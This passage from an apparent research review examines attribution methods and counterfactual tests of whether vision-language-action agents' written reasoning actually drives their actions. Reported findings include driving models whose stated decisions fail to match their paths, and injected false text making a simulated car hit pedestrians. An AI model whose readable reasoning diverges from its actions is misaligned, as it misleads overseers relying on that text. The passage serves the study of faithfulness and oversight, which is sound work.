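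Completeness fixes the sum of the scores, but how that sum is divided between the inputs can depend on the neutral input. Suppose *F* = *x*₁ × *x*₂ and both inputs are 1, so the output is 1. If the neutral input is (0, 0), the path runs through the points (α, α). The gradient for *x*₁ equals *x*₂, which averages 0.5 along the path, so *x*₁ scores 0.5, and by symmetry so does *x*₂. If the neutral input is (0, 1), *x*₂ stays at 1 along the path. The gradient for *x*₁ is then always 1, so *x*₁ scores 1, and *x*₂ scores 0 because it never changes.

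An agent might heat an egg only when its description mentions both an egg and a microwave. If researchers compare that description with a neutral text that mentions neither, the two words would share the credit for the decision. If the neutral text already mentions a microwave, "egg" would get all the credit. Both explanations are correct for their own comparison, so a reader has to know which neutral text the researchers used.

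Researchers choose different neutral inputs. *Real Images, Worse Judgments* (2026) replaced the user's text with padding tokens and the picture with a black image, while *Self-Critique and Refinement for Faithful Natural Language Explanations* (2025) used the end-of-text token. A black image can cause trouble when the method scores pixels directly, because *x*ᵢ − *x*′ᵢ is zero for a pixel that is already black, so its score is zero however much it matters. One image in VIPER's potato episode shows a black fridge, and much of that fridge could be missing from such a heatmap. Aissi and colleagues do not report which neutral text or image they used.

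### From action to word to pixel

VIPER's explanation of a single action takes five steps:

1. Mistral-7B chooses an action. Integrated gradients scores each token in the description for its contribution to that action, and VIPER keeps the tokens with the highest scores.
2. For each important word, such as "egg", integrated gradients scores every pixel for its contribution to Florence-2's choice of that word. The scores form a heatmap.
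3. VIPER groups neighbouring high-scoring pixels into connected components and keeps the top *n*, where *n* is the number of such objects in the text. For one egg, it keeps one component.
4. The watershed algorithm turns each component into an outline. It treats the image as a landscape with ridges along the edges of objects, and floods it from each component until the water reaches a ridge.
5. VIPER draws a bounding box around the outline.

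The first two steps have to be separate because the description is made of discrete words. Florence-2 always picks the most probable next token, so a tiny change to a pixel almost never changes the text. The gradient from the pixel through the text to the action is therefore zero nearly everywhere, and integrated gradients would attribute none of the action to the pixels.

Combining the two passes does not measure how a pixel affected the action. Suppose one patch raises the probability of the word "egg" from 0.6 to 0.95, and so gets a high score in the second pass. At 0.6, "egg" was already the most probable word, so Florence-2 would have written it without the patch, and Mistral-7B could have received the same description. A patch could also change the action by slightly altering several words, none of which scored highly enough for VIPER to trace.

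Yamaguchi and Nishida kept a gradient running through text during training by replacing each choice of a single word with a weighted mixture of the whole vocabulary, a technique called the Gumbel-softmax trick. But once trained, their model writes ordinary words, so a gradient through the mixture would explain something slightly different from the text people read.

Chaining attributions can work if researchers test the whole chain. *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (2025) linked the prompt to the final answer through the text the model generated in between. On two datasets, adding these links to five existing attribution methods improved faithfulness scores in all 40 comparisons, by 11% on average. However, these links were all within a single language model, while VIPER's links cross from one model to another.

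The last three steps of VIPER's procedure make the result look more precise than the heatmap is. The outline follows edges in the image, so a neat box around an egg is weak evidence that the heatmap was focused on the egg. The procedure also finds a region for any word it starts from, so if Florence-2 described an egg that wasn't there, VIPER would still draw a box around whatever scored highest. Checking what is inside that box could help a person work out what the model had mistaken for an egg.

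### What the sink and the apple show

In one example from Aissi and colleagues, the agent chooses a correct action, and the words "sink" and "cups" score highly. The second pass then finds both objects in the image, which suggests that Florence-2 used the right parts of the image when it wrote those words.

The example is weaker evidence that the words drove the action. Some word always scores highest, even if the agent was mostly following the goal, its past actions or the list of possible commands. By completeness, if the neutral input replaces only the description, the word scores add up to the description's whole effect on the action's score. A total close to zero would suggest that the description had little effect, although large positive and negative effects could also cancel out. Aissi and colleagues highlight the top words but do not report the totals.

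In the second example, the goal requires an egg, but the agent takes an apple. The description mentions the apple but no egg, and "apple" scores highly. Aissi and colleagues conclude that the error came from the perception module. The scores support only part of that explanation. They link the action to the apple, but they cannot show that the egg is missing, because a word that is not in the text receives no score. Readers learn that by comparing the description with the goal, so they could make the same diagnosis without integrated gradients.

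The potato episode also makes it hard to blame perception alone, because Aissi and colleagues found a reasoning error there as well. An agent that needs an egg could likewise keep searching instead of taking an apple.

Scoring only the chosen action leaves out the alternatives. If the word "counter" raises the scores of "take apple" and "take egg" equally, it contributes to the chosen action but doesn't explain why the agent preferred the apple. Attributing the difference between the two scores would be more informative. *Jacobian Scopes* (Liu, Zadeoğlu and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence that looking beyond a single output helps. Its methods measure how each word affects a model's whole set of next-word probabilities or its confidence. In tests that removed words, they did significantly better than established gradient methods in 10 of 12 combinations of model and dataset.

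### The comparison with the image-fed agent

Aissi and colleagues also applied integrated gradients to an agent that receives the image directly. The heatmaps for its actions were noisy, and the resulting bounding box covered the whole image. They present this as evidence that the text makes VIPER easier to explain.

Two differences make this comparison uneven. First, VIPER's heatmap explains a word, usually the name of one object, whereas the other agent's heatmap explains an action. A heatmap for the word "egg" should highlight the egg, but "go to countertop 2" may have no obvious right region, since choosing where to go can depend on everything in view. Second, Florence-2 was still an ordinary captioner when it produced VIPER's heatmaps, while the image-fed agent had been fine-tuned to choose actions.

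A fairer test would explain the same thing in both agents. Researchers could cover one region of the image at a time, rerun each agent from the beginning, and record how much the probability of its action changed. VIPER would write a new description each time. If its results remained more focused, researchers could attribute the difference to the text bottleneck.

The introduction to the VIPER paper mentions "various quantitative results" as evidence that the text helps explain decisions. The paper reports many success rates but does not measure whether its word scores or heatmaps are correct. This is surprising because Aissi and colleagues describe the second pass as a form of object segmentation, which researchers normally score against the true outlines of objects.

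### How researchers test attributions

One common test deletes the words or pixels with the highest attribution scores. If the attribution is faithful, the output should change a lot. The opposite test keeps only the highest-scoring parts and checks whether the output stays the same. Both tests need random deletions as a control, because removing almost anything can change a model's output. The tests also create unusual inputs, such as a sentence full of gaps, and the output may change because the input is unusual rather than because information is missing.

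Another test replaces the model's trained weights with random ones. This removes what the network learned about eggs, so its heatmap for "egg" should change completely. If the heatmap still traces the egg, it probably reflects edges in the image. The test would be especially useful for VIPER because the watershed algorithm follows edges regardless of what the model has learned.

Researchers also compare highlighted regions with the true outlines of objects. High overlap shows that the heatmap falls where a person would expect, which makes it plausible but not necessarily faithful. *GLIMPSE* (2025) notes that this comparison can also penalise a good explanation. If a model invents an object because of a shadow, a faithful heatmap should highlight the shadow.

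Yamaguchi and Nishida applied the overlap test to heatmaps from their explanation bottleneck model, which classifies images using a written explanation. The heatmaps come from attention between the text and the image, not from integrated gradients. The table compares the trained model with one that used a frozen captioner.

| Measure | Frozen captioner | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Pixels correctly labelled as object or background | 78.7% | 80.9% |
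| Mean overlap with the true region | 57.9% | 60.8% |
| Mean average precision | 79.7% | 80.2% |

Overlap here is the area shared by the predicted and true regions, divided by the total area they cover together. Training improved all three scores, but only by 0.5 to 2.9 points. In these tests the heatmaps found the main object in a photograph fairly well, but that doesn't show that the classifier relied on the highlighted pixels. A single prominent object is also easier to find than a potato on a crowded counter.

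### How well the word scores hold up

The most relevant evidence for VIPER's first pass comes from *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (Huang and Chan, 2026), because one of the models tested is a version of Mistral-7B. Huang and Chan randomly blanked out words, with probabilities based on each word's attribution score, and measured how much the model's next-word probabilities changed. They also tested random scores as a control.

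Their main improvement was to make every method keep the same expected number of words. In an earlier version of the test, random scores preserved Llama's output on film reviews better than integrated gradients did. But the random scores kept about 80 words on average and integrated gradients only 18, so the comparison mostly reflected how much text was left.

The table gives averages over five datasets, and higher is better throughout.

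| Model and test | Integrated gradients | Random scores |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral, removing high-scoring words | 0.499 | 0.499 |
| Mistral, keeping high-scoring words | 0.458 | 0.365 |
| Llama, removing high-scoring words | 0.864 | 0.779 |
| Llama, keeping high-scoring words | 0.504 | 0.427 |

On Mistral, integrated gradients beat random scores on all five datasets when the test kept high-scoring words, but on only two when it removed them. On Llama, more than half of the method's lead over random scores in the removal test came from a single dataset. The method therefore finds words that help preserve the output, but the model can often produce that output without them.

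Repetition could explain part of this. One of VIPER's descriptions mentions an egg in front of a microwave, then mentions the egg again in the next sentence. Removing only one mention might change nothing, even if the agent's decision depends on there being an egg.

A more serious problem for VIPER is that most of the methods Huang and Chan tested beat random scores only when more than half of the words remained, while VIPER's explanations consist of just a few top words. Huang and Chan could not tell whether the models needed more context or the methods had ranked the top words in the wrong order.

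The top words can also be misleading without their neighbours. In one negative film review, several methods highlighted "positive" but missed the phrase "very little positive". PRISM's descriptions carry a similar risk because they often report that an object is absent. Highlighting only "CDs" in the phrase "no CDs" would give the wrong impression.

*DMDIntel* (2026) found a similar pattern in the detection of hateful posts. Masking the words that integrated gradients ranked highest lowered accuracy considerably, so those words did matter. But the method gave most weight to a few explicit terms and missed others that were essential in context. It may suit household descriptions better than film reviews or hateful posts, because household descriptions are mostly object names, but nobody has published the equivalent test on VIPER.

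### How well the heatmaps hold up

How well an attribution method works on images can depend heavily on the model. *Where do Large Vision-Language Models Look at when Answering Questions?* (Xing, Kuo and colleagues, 2025) compared three kinds of heatmap on two VLMs. IIA is a close relative of integrated gradients, and Grad-CAM is an older method designed for image classifiers. The table averages the results over four sets of questions. A good heatmap should have a low deletion score and a high insertion score. The insertion score measures how quickly the answer recovers as the heatmap's top regions are restored to a blurred image.

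| Method | LLaVA-1.5, deletion | LLaVA-1.5, insertion | LLaVA-OneVision, deletion | LLaVA-OneVision, insertion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.68 | 0.44 | 0.38 | 0.54 |
| IIA | 0.39 | 0.85 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Xing and colleagues' method | 0.35 | 0.90 | 0.30 | 0.84 |

IIA was far better than Grad-CAM on LLaVA-1.5, but on LLaVA-OneVision it was much worse at deletion and only slightly better at insertion. LLaVA-OneVision processes the image at several resolutions, which makes it harder to trace a score back to a location. Good results on one VLM are therefore weak evidence that a method will work on Florence-2. The new method's lead is less impressive than it looks, because the method searches for the heatmap that does best at deletion and insertion, the same two measures the table reports.

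Some words also depend very little on the image. Once a model has written "Leonardo", it can continue with "da Vinci" without the image. On one set of questions, blurring the whole image lowered the probability of LLaVA-1.5's answer by less than 30% in a quarter of cases. A heatmap for such an answer would still have a brightest spot, even though the image had little effect on the answer.

Captions have the same problem, and it affects VIPER's second pass directly. After "a kitchen sink sitting under a", a model could easily guess "window" without the image. *Seeing It or Not?* (2025) covered and uncovered parts of images and tracked the probability LLaVA-1.5 gave to a single word. The probability showed no consistent trend, which the paper attributes mainly to the influence of earlier words. It used only eight examples, so it suggests there is a problem but doesn't establish how common it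 is.

*Evidence Recomposition and Predictive Context Residualization for Visual Attribution* (2025) offers a closer template for testing VIPER. It keeps the caption before an object word such as "cows" fixed, removes the top-ranked image regions, and measures how much less probable the word becomes. It removes only small regions, because a mostly blank image is so unlike the training data that any drop in probability may have little to do with the cows. Its own attribution method did best on all four VLMs tested. Researchers could run the same test on Florence-2 with VIPER's descriptions.

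### What no attribution method can guarantee

Some of these failures follow from the mathematics of the methods. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) covers methods that are complete and linear, including integrated gradients. A method is linear if its scores for a sum of two models are the sums of its scores for each model. The paper proves that for models as flexible as neural networks, such methods can do no better than random guessing on certain questions about a model's behaviour, such as how its output responds to small changes in the input.

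The functions *F*(*x*) = *x* and *G*(*x*) = 3*x* − 2*x*² show how this can happen. Both are 0 at *x* = 0 and 1 at *x* = 1, so by completeness their only input scores 1 in both cases. But increasing *x* slightly from 1 raises *F* and lowers *G*, so anyone who used the score to predict the effect of a small increase would be wrong about one of them.

Under the theorem, integrated gradients can still work, but a high score is no guarantee by itself, so researchers have to check the method on the question they care about. Bilodeau and colleagues suggest a simpler alternative, defining the question and running the model repeatedly on changed inputs. This suits a text bottleneck well. If a description names ten objects, an investigator can remove or replace each one and rerun the reasoning module, which takes ten runs. Testing every pair of objects takes another 45.

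Words that often occur together create a further difficulty. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) gives a computer-checked proof that when inputs are strongly correlated, no ranking of them can be faithful, stable and complete for a single model. A stable ranking stays the same when the model is retrained from a different random start. In kitchen descriptions, "sink" and "tap" often appear together. One trained copy of Mistral-7B might rely more on "sink" and another on "tap", so the ranking could change even though both agents behaved alike. The paper's experiments used decision-tree models, and the size of the effect in language models is unknown.

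### Attribution in agents that see the image

Most attribution research on embodied agents concerns agents that act directly from images. Jain, Tamarapalli and colleagues (2023) did an early study of this kind, *MAEA*, on four agents trained on ALFRED household tasks. They multiplied each internal feature by its gradient and summed the results to estimate how much the instruction, the image and the previous action contributed to each decision.

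Jain and colleagues then compared the trained agents with randomly initialised copies. Before training, two of the four agents drew most of their attribution from the previous action. After training, attribution in one of these was spread fairly evenly across the inputs, with a preference for the image, while the other slightly favoured the instruction. This shows that the attribution scores respond to what the agents learned, but it doesn't fully test the scores' accuracy, since they did not remove the inputs and measure the effect. A similar breakdown for VIPER could show how much its description matters compared with the goal and past actions.

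In navigation, the relevant parts of an instruction change as the agent moves. An agent might have to "walk past the pool table, then stop in front of the television". When it stops, its stored images may still show the pool table, although that part of the instruction is finished. *Explaining Navigation Decisions* (Yao, Ding and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that accounts for this.

For every pair of an instruction word *i* and an image patch *j*, the method multiplies the model's attention *A* by the gradient of the chosen action's score *F*, and keeps only positive results:

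*M*(*i*, *j*) = Σ max(0, *A*(*i*, *j*) × ∂*F*/∂*A*(*i*, *j*))

The sum gives more weight to the parts of the network that affect the action most. Adding up the scores for each word shows which part of the instruction an image relates to. The average position of those words gives the image a stage between 0, for the first word, and 1, for the last. The method then uses earlier images to adjust the current heatmap, giving more weight to those at a similar stage. With the published settings, an image half an instruction away gets about 14% of the weight of one at the same stage. Finally, the method filters out isolated bright spots.

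To test faithfulness, Yao and colleagues masked the highlighted regions, measured how much the log probability of the chosen action fell, and subtracted the average fall from random masks. They also measured precision, or how well the highlighted regions matched objects relevant to the instruction. The table shows the results for the agent NaVILA on continuous versions of Room-to-Room and RxR, a related navigation test. DEX-AR and TAM are recent heatmap methods for VLMs.

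| Method | Room-to-Room, masking | Room-to-Room, precision | RxR, masking | RxR, precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DEX-AR | 0.15 | 9% | 0.21 | 7% |
| TAM | 0.15 | 7% | 0.23 | 6% |
| Grad-CAM | 0.18 | 36% | 0.278 | 29% |
| Stage-aware method | 0.32 | 44% | 0.285 | 42% |

On Room-to-Room, the new method's score of 0.32 means that masking the regions it highlighted cut the action's probability by about 27% more than random masking did. The equivalent figure for Grad-CAM is 16%. On RxR, the two methods are almost level, at about 25% and 24%, but the new method has a clearer advantage in precision, which measures whether a heatmap matches what people consider relevant.

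The stage-aware adjustment contributes less than the paper's title suggests. The method already scored 0.27 on Room-to-Room without the adjustment or the filter. Adding only the adjustment raised the score by about 0.01, and adding only the filter raised it by about 0.04.

Yao and colleagues also found that TAM's heatmaps were 97% similar across different stages of a route, compared with 57% for heatmaps from their own method. Heatmaps that barely change while an agent moves from a staircase to a sofa probably don't explain its decisions well. The masking test is better evidence, though, because a heatmap can change from step to step and still be wrong.

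Yao and colleagues then used the method to diagnose failures. In one, the agent was told to pass a stove on the way into a dining room, but it turned towards the stove. The word "stove" had a high score and "passing by" a low one, so they concluded that the agent had found the landmark but neglected the action. This explanation is plausible, but they already knew how the agent had failed when they read the scores. They could have tested the explanation by rewording "passing by" and rerunning the agent.

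### Masking the image and watching the action

Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Embodied Interpretability*, avoid gradients altogether. They blur random parts of the camera images, run a VLA again, and measure how far its planned movement changes. With *N* random masks, region *i* gets the score

*S*ᵢ = Σₖ (1 − *m*ᵢₖ) × ‖*a*ₖ − *a*‖² / (*N*(1 − *p*))

Here *a* is the original action and *a*ₖ is the action under mask *k*. *m*ᵢₖ is 1 if the region stays visible and 0 if the mask blurs it, and *p* is the probability that the region stays visible. A region scores highly if blurring it tends to change the action a lot.

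They applied this to π0.5, a VLA that controls a simulated robot arm, on 41 tasks. For each task, they calculated what share of the top-scoring 10% of the image fell on things irrelevant to the task, such as walls and shadows. The robot succeeded less often on tasks where this share was larger, with a correlation of −0.77.

That strong relationship suggests that attribution can help predict which tasks an agent will fail, but it does not prove that looking at the background causes failure. Unfamiliarity with a task could both lower success and scatter the scores. Of the 41 tasks, the robot succeeded 59% of the time on the 18 from training and 24% of the time on the 23 new ones. Zhang and colleagues also tried five cut-offs and highlighted the 10% one because it gave the strongest correlation.

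In another test, they altered the background in 1,000 episodes and checked whether the heatmap changed more when the action changed more. The correlations were 0.64 to 0.78 for their method and 0.49 to 0.64 for attention maps. Their method has a built-in advantage in this test because it calculates its scores from changes in the action. They did not compare it with integrated gradients.

The main drawback is speed. A single decision took 0.08 seconds, but explaining it with 100 masks took 5.2 seconds, which is too slow for a moving robot but acceptable for investigating a failure afterwards. For a text-bottleneck agent that needs about two seconds per step, 100 masks would take around three and a half minutes if run one after another. This would directly measure how each image region affects the action, including any effect that passes through several words at once. The 100 rewritten descriptions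 would also show which words changed.

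## If the agent can also see the image, does it act on what it wrote?

Some vision-language-action models (VLAs) write text before they act, called embodied chain-of-thought. People can read this text like the descriptions in a text bottleneck, but the model can still see the image, so its action may depend little on what it wrote. Researchers test this by changing the text and checking whether the action changes. Some models respond to the new meaning, while others respond more when the text is missing or meaningless than when the decision it states is reversed.

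### How embodied chain-of-thought works

Zawalski and colleagues introduced the method for robot arms in 2024. As Duan, Zhang and colleagues explain in *Fast ECoT* (2025), the model restates the task, writes a plan, picks out the current subtask and the next movement, and lists the objects it sees. It then generates the action. If *c* is the text, *o* the image, *g* the goal and *h* the history, the model samples

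*c* from P(*c* | *o*, *g*, *h*), then *a* from P(*a* | *c*, *o*, *g*, *h*)

A strict text bottleneck would leave *o* out of the second step. Here that step also receives the image, so the model can choose an action without relying on the text. The text mediates the action, in Foutter and colleagues' sense, only if the model has learned to base its actions on the text.

Zawalski and colleagues also had people correct the text during a run. This raised success on the hardest tasks from 32% to 80%, according to *Altered Thoughts, Altered Actions* (Trinh, Azam and colleagues, 2026). The result shows that text can steer the robot, but it is weaker evidence that the robot's own text produces its ordinary actions, because a person's correction can add information that the model lacked.

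More recent driving models use shorter text. *Alpamayo-R1* (2025) describes an NVIDIA model that takes images from several cameras and the car's recent motion, writes a driving decision with its cause, and generates a path for about the next six seconds. NVIDIA wants the text to shape the path directly as well as explain it, and suggests that readable reasons could support safety checks while the car is driving. The model has driven on city streets, taking 99 milliseconds per decision. In difficult cases, it planned up to 12% more accurately than a version that generated only a path. Writing text may therefore help the model drive, but this result doesn't show that a particular sentence caused a particular manoeuvre.

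The models in this section differ in what they write and in how the text can affect the action.

| Model | What it writes | How the text can affect the action |
|---|---|---|
| Alpamayo-R1 and Alpamayo-1.5 (driving) | One sentence with a decision and its cause | A path generator draws on the model's internal representations of the images and the text |
| AutoVLA (driving) | A longer, structured chain of reasoning | The text stays in the model's context while it generates action tokens |
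| ORION (driving) | Answers to several rounds of questions about the scene | The path generator receives a summary vector instead of the words |
| DeepThinkVLA (robot arm) | The objects in the scene and the next movement | The text stays in the model's context while it generates ten movements |

### Editing the text of four driving models

Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, tested all four driving models in the table. They kept the images fixed, edited the text each model had written, and had it generate the path again. They made five kinds of edit:

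| Edit | What replaces the original text |
|---|---|
| Deleted | Nothing |
| Filler | Meaningless symbols of the same length |
| Rewritten | A different decision, such as nudging right instead of left |
| Negated | A fixed template that rejects the decision, such as "no need to stop" |
| Swapped | A decision the model wrote for another scene |

Even a harmless change of wording can shift the path slightly. Manalu and colleagues therefore also paraphrased each text without changing its meaning, and subtracted the shift that this caused:

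effect of an edit = *D*(*a*_edited, *a*_own) − *D*(*a*_paraphrased, *a*_own)

Here *D* is the average distance between matching points on two paths, and *a*_own is the path that follows from the model's own text. To compare models, the researchers also blanked the camera images and measured how far the path moved. For Alpamayo-1.5, blanking the cameras moved the path 3.28 metres. The rewritten text moved it 0.64 metres further than the paraphrase did, which is 19% of the effect of blanking.

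The table gives each effect as a share of the blanking effect. DriveLM has 799 test scenes and PhysicalAI-AV has 349.

| Model and test set | Deleted | Filler | Rewritten | Negated | Swapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpamayo-1.5, PhysicalAI-AV | 0% | 3% | 19% | 18% | 14% |
| Alpamayo-R1, PhysicalAI-AV | 7% | 1% | 15% | 3% | 2% |
| AutoVLA, PhysicalAI-AV | 26% | 17% | 10% | 1% | 4% |
| AutoVLA, DriveLM | 19% | 17% | 8% | 1% | 1% |
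| ORION, DriveLM | 7% | 8% | −1% | 4% | 1% |

Alpamayo-1.5 was the only model that responded clearly to all three changes of meaning, but deleting its text changed its planned path no more than paraphrasing the text did. It could apparently plan much the same path from the images and the car's motion alone, though a contradictory sentence could still change that path. Showing that a model follows edited text therefore doesn't show that the original text produced the original action.

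AutoVLA and ORION reacted most to missing or meaningless text. Both learned to drive with text, so removing it may disrupt them regardless of its content. Rewriting the text to call for a different action changed ORION's path no more than paraphrasing it did.

Manalu and colleagues conclude that the text and the driving are only weakly connected. The evidence is good for AutoVLA and ORION, but for Alpamayo-1.5 it depends on how far the path should have moved, which blanking the cameras does not show. A car that nudges left instead of right might end up only a metre from its original path, while one that stops instead of continuing at 10 metres per second could end up tens of metres short. Rewriting the text moved the end of Alpamayo-1.5's path by an average of 2.1 metres more than paraphrasing did. That would be a full response to a changed nudge but a very weak response to a decision to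 stop. They do not report the two kinds of decision separately.

Their distances also have no direction, so a path that moved two metres the wrong way would count as much as one that followed the new text.

### Does the path move the way the text implies?

Nguyen, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *VLADriveBench*, did measure which way the text shifts the plan. They gave the model Alpamayo-1.5 false text on an empty road in CARLA, a driving simulator. Text about a car ahead shortened the distance the model planned to cover in two seconds by 0.39 metres, text about a pedestrian shortened it by 0.35 metres, and text that called for acceleration lengthened it by 0.08 metres. When the researchers repeated the false text about a car at every step, the vehicle was 20 metres behind its normal position after about six seconds. As a check, they fed the model its own text through the same procedure, and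 the path did not change.

Alpamayo-1.5 sometimes acted on the text even when the image showed danger. Without interference, it stopped for every obstacle. When the text falsely reported a clear road, it hit a pedestrian near the kerb in all four trials and a pedestrian in the middle of the lane in three of four. It still stopped for a car that blocked the lane. Nguyen and colleagues conclude that the text can override the image when an object is less prominent, but not when it is very prominent. They warn that CARLA's artificial images are unfamiliar to the model, which probably makes it rely on the text more than it would on a real road.

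ORION was tested in a familiar setting, since its training data came from CARLA. Nguyen and colleagues took text that ORION had written while braking and inserted it at every step of another drive. The distance ORION planned to travel over three seconds fell by 0.437 metres on average, and by 0.429 metres when they shuffled the words into nonsense. It fell by 0.846 metres when they replaced the whole text with repetitions of the word "depicts". The text affected ORION's path, but its ordinary meaning did not explain how.

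Alpamayo-1.5 was more responsive than ORION to the meaning of its text, though a person reading the logs would probably think the opposite. ORION's stated and actual changes of speed were compatible in 74% to 100% of cases, depending on the situation and the distance to the obstacle. Alpamayo-1.5's agreement fell as low as 13% in one situation, partly because it kept writing that the car should brake after the car had already slowed to a crawl.

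Chembu, Rao and colleagues (2026), in *CausalDriveBench*, got a different result for Alpamayo-1.5. They inserted five conflicting texts, including instructions to brake at once and to turn left, but none noticeably changed the car's path. They conclude that the reasoning is decorative. But they used a single scene, in which the car was accelerating through a green light. The text also had no effect when they masked both the cameras and the car's past motion. A complete lack of response is hard to reconcile with the other two studies, and could mean the inserted text did not reach the path generator properly.

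Manalu and colleagues' larger test on real driving data deserves more weight than that single scene. Together with the CARLA results, it suggests that the meaning of Alpamayo-1.5's text influences its path, though nobody has established by how much in ordinary driving.

### Removing an object the text mentions

Manalu and colleagues also changed the images. If a model's text gave a stopped truck as its reason, for example, they erased the truck from every camera view and ran the model again from the beginning. They used an editing tool that also removes shadows and reflections, since these could reveal the truck. Five people rated samples of the tool's output at 4.6 out of 5 on average. The test covered 157 objects for Alpamayo-1.5, 164 for Alpamayo-R1 and 104 for AutoVLA.

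None of the models kept describing the missing object as present. This suggests that the text responds to the image instead of repeating reasons that are common in driving. It doesn't establish that the truck was the reason for the original manoeuvre, because that would also require the path to change sensibly once the truck was gone.

An agent that can also see the image sometimes doesn't act on what it wrote. In one example, Alpamayo-1.5 first wrote that it would nudge right because of a truck on the left of its lane. With the truck erased, it wrote that it would nudge left because a vehicle was entering from the right, but its path stayed almost the same. Manalu and colleagues inspected all the pairs by hand but do not report how many had such a mismatch, so it is unclear how common the problem is.

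### Stated direction, driven direction and bends in the road

In a third test, Manalu and colleagues changed neither the text nor the images. They took the scenes where a model had written that it would go left or right and checked which side its path ended on.

| Model and test set | Path ended on the stated side | Typical gap between "left" and "right" paths |
|---|---|---|
| AutoVLA, DriveLM | 187 of 202 (93%) | 7.06 m |
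| AutoVLA, PhysicalAI-AV | 66 of 74 (89%) | Not reported |
| Alpamayo-R1, PhysicalAI-AV | 59 of 121 (49%) | 0.27 m |
| Alpamayo-1.5, PhysicalAI-AV | 71 of 155 (46%) | 0.01 m |

The gap is the distance between the median endpoints of the two groups of paths. For both Alpamayo models, the stated direction predicted the side no better than chance. Manalu and colleagues take this as a sign that the text does not describe the manoeuvre.

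The shape of the road could explain part of the result. Alpamayo gives its path in coordinates fixed to the car's position and heading at the moment of the decision. If the road bends right, a car that nudges left within its lane can still end up to the right of where it was pointing. Over a distance *s* on a bend of radius *R*, the road moves sideways by about *s*²/2*R*. At 10 metres per second a car covers 60 metres in six seconds, so a bend with a radius of 500 metres moves the endpoint sideways by 3.6 metres. A nudge around a parked truck might be half a metre. A bend with a radius of 3.6 kilometres, which looks almost straight, could cancel that out, and so could an initial heading half a degree off the direction of the road.

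If most of Alpamayo's statements concern nudges, and the road bends left as often as right, about half the paths would end on the stated side even if the car carried out every nudge. If bends were the only other influence, the left-nudge and right-nudge paths should still end about a metre apart on average. But if endpoints vary by several metres from scene to scene, chance could easily hide that gap in a sample of 155. The car may also have returned to the middle of its lane by the end of the six seconds.

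AutoVLA's much wider gap suggests that it mostly mentions a direction at real turns, where a slight bend makes no difference. On PhysicalAI-AV it committed to a side in fewer than half as many scenes as Alpamayo-1.5. It also receives a driving instruction, which could independently lead it to write "left" and to steer left. That would fit the editing test, in which changing AutoVLA's stated decision had little effect on its path.

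Manalu and colleagues do not report correcting for bends in the road. They could measure the car's position relative to its lane, or compare two paths from the same scene, one produced with the original text and one with the direction in the text reversed. The bend would affect both paths equally, so any sideways difference between them would come from the text.

### Removing the text during training

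Song, Huai and colleagues (2025), in *More Than Meets the Eye?*, removed information before training instead of editing the text afterwards. They built about 50,000 examples from real drives, each with camera images, a reasoning text by GPT-4.1, and "textual priors" (the car's current speed and state, its recent positions and its navigation goal). GPT-4.1 had access to the true positions of nearby objects and the path the human driver went on to take, and its text explained that path.

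They then trained versions of the same VLM on different parts of this information and scored each version's planned path over three seconds. The open-loop score compares the plan with the human driver's path. For the closed-loop score, a simulated car follows the plan among traffic that does not react to the car.

| Information in training | Open-loop score | Closed-loop score | Collisions |
|---|---|---|---|
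| Images, reasoning text and all priors | 92.6 | 92.4 | 2.2% |
| Images and all priors | 92.6 | 92.6 | 2.6% |
| All priors only | 92.9 | 92.5 | 2.5% |
| Images, text and priors without past positions | 82.8 | 87.9 | 5.1% |
| Images, text and navigation goal | 57.7 | 81.3 | 5.3% |
| Images and text, no priors | 54.6 | 79.2 | 6.6% |

The version with neither images nor reasoning text scored as well as the full version. Removing the priors lowered scores by a large amount. Two other VLMs showed the same pattern, and further reinforcement learning barely changed the full version's scores. Song and colleagues conclude that the reasoning is a by-product of training and that planning relies on the priors.

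The result is partly due to the test, because most cars continue roughly as they were going for three seconds, so their speed and recent positions predict the path well. Images and reasoning would probably matter more if the test covered a longer period or used scenes where something unexpected happens.

This experiment also doesn't establish what causes the path, because it compares models with different weights. A model that never learns to write reasoning may find another way to plan equally well. The model that does write reasoning could therefore depend heavily on its text and still drive no better. Editing one trained model's text while keeping its weights and the images the same tests whether that model uses its text.

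Song and colleagues replaced the written decision with an incompatible one from another scene and let the full version of their model finish its plan. The open-loop score went from 92.56 to 92.39. They do not report how far individual paths moved, but a model that followed contradictory decisions should have scored much worse. Replacing the images with a contradictory scene also barely changed the score, so this model appears to have used neither the text nor the images. The first test edits the text of a fixed model, although Manalu and colleagues say that the paper has no such test, possibly because they had an earlier version in mind.

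Their other evidence is less clear. During planning, 19% of the model's final-layer attention went to its own reasoning, 27% to the priors and 2% to the images. They describe reasoning and planning as almost entirely disconnected, but 19% is a sizeable share, and attention is in any case a poor measure of influence.

They also gave the model false information about the car's motion. Adding a sideways velocity equal to 10% of the car's speed moved the planned endpoint by 5.9 metres on average, about twice as far as the false velocity would carry the car. When they mirrored the car's past path, in every case they inspected the model wrote correct reasoning for a turn in one direction but planned a turn in the other. A driver needs to know the car's speed, so some sensitivity to it is reasonable. The mirrored paths are more troubling because a reader would see sound reasoning beside a plan that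 contradicts it.

### Robot arms: when the text matters and when it doesn't

Two studies of DeepThinkVLA seem to contradict each other. Trinh and colleagues tested it on ten simulated tabletop tasks set in the same scene, so the robot cannot tell from the image whether it should turn on the stove or move a bowl. The researchers replaced object names in the instruction, in the text the robot wrote, or in both.

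| Instruction | Text before the action | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | The model's own | 97.3% |
| Correct | The model's own, with wrong objects | 76.5% |
| Wrong objects | The model's own, based on the wrong instruction | 11.5% |
| Wrong objects | Text the model wrote for the correct instruction | 59.3% |

In the last two rows, the robot has the same wrong instruction. Giving it the right text raised success by 48 percentage points, with gains on all ten tasks. The robot must have used the content of the text, because nothing else told it the real goal. But Trinh and colleagues had expected the right text to bring success within 5 to 15 points of the normal rate, and it fell 38 points short.

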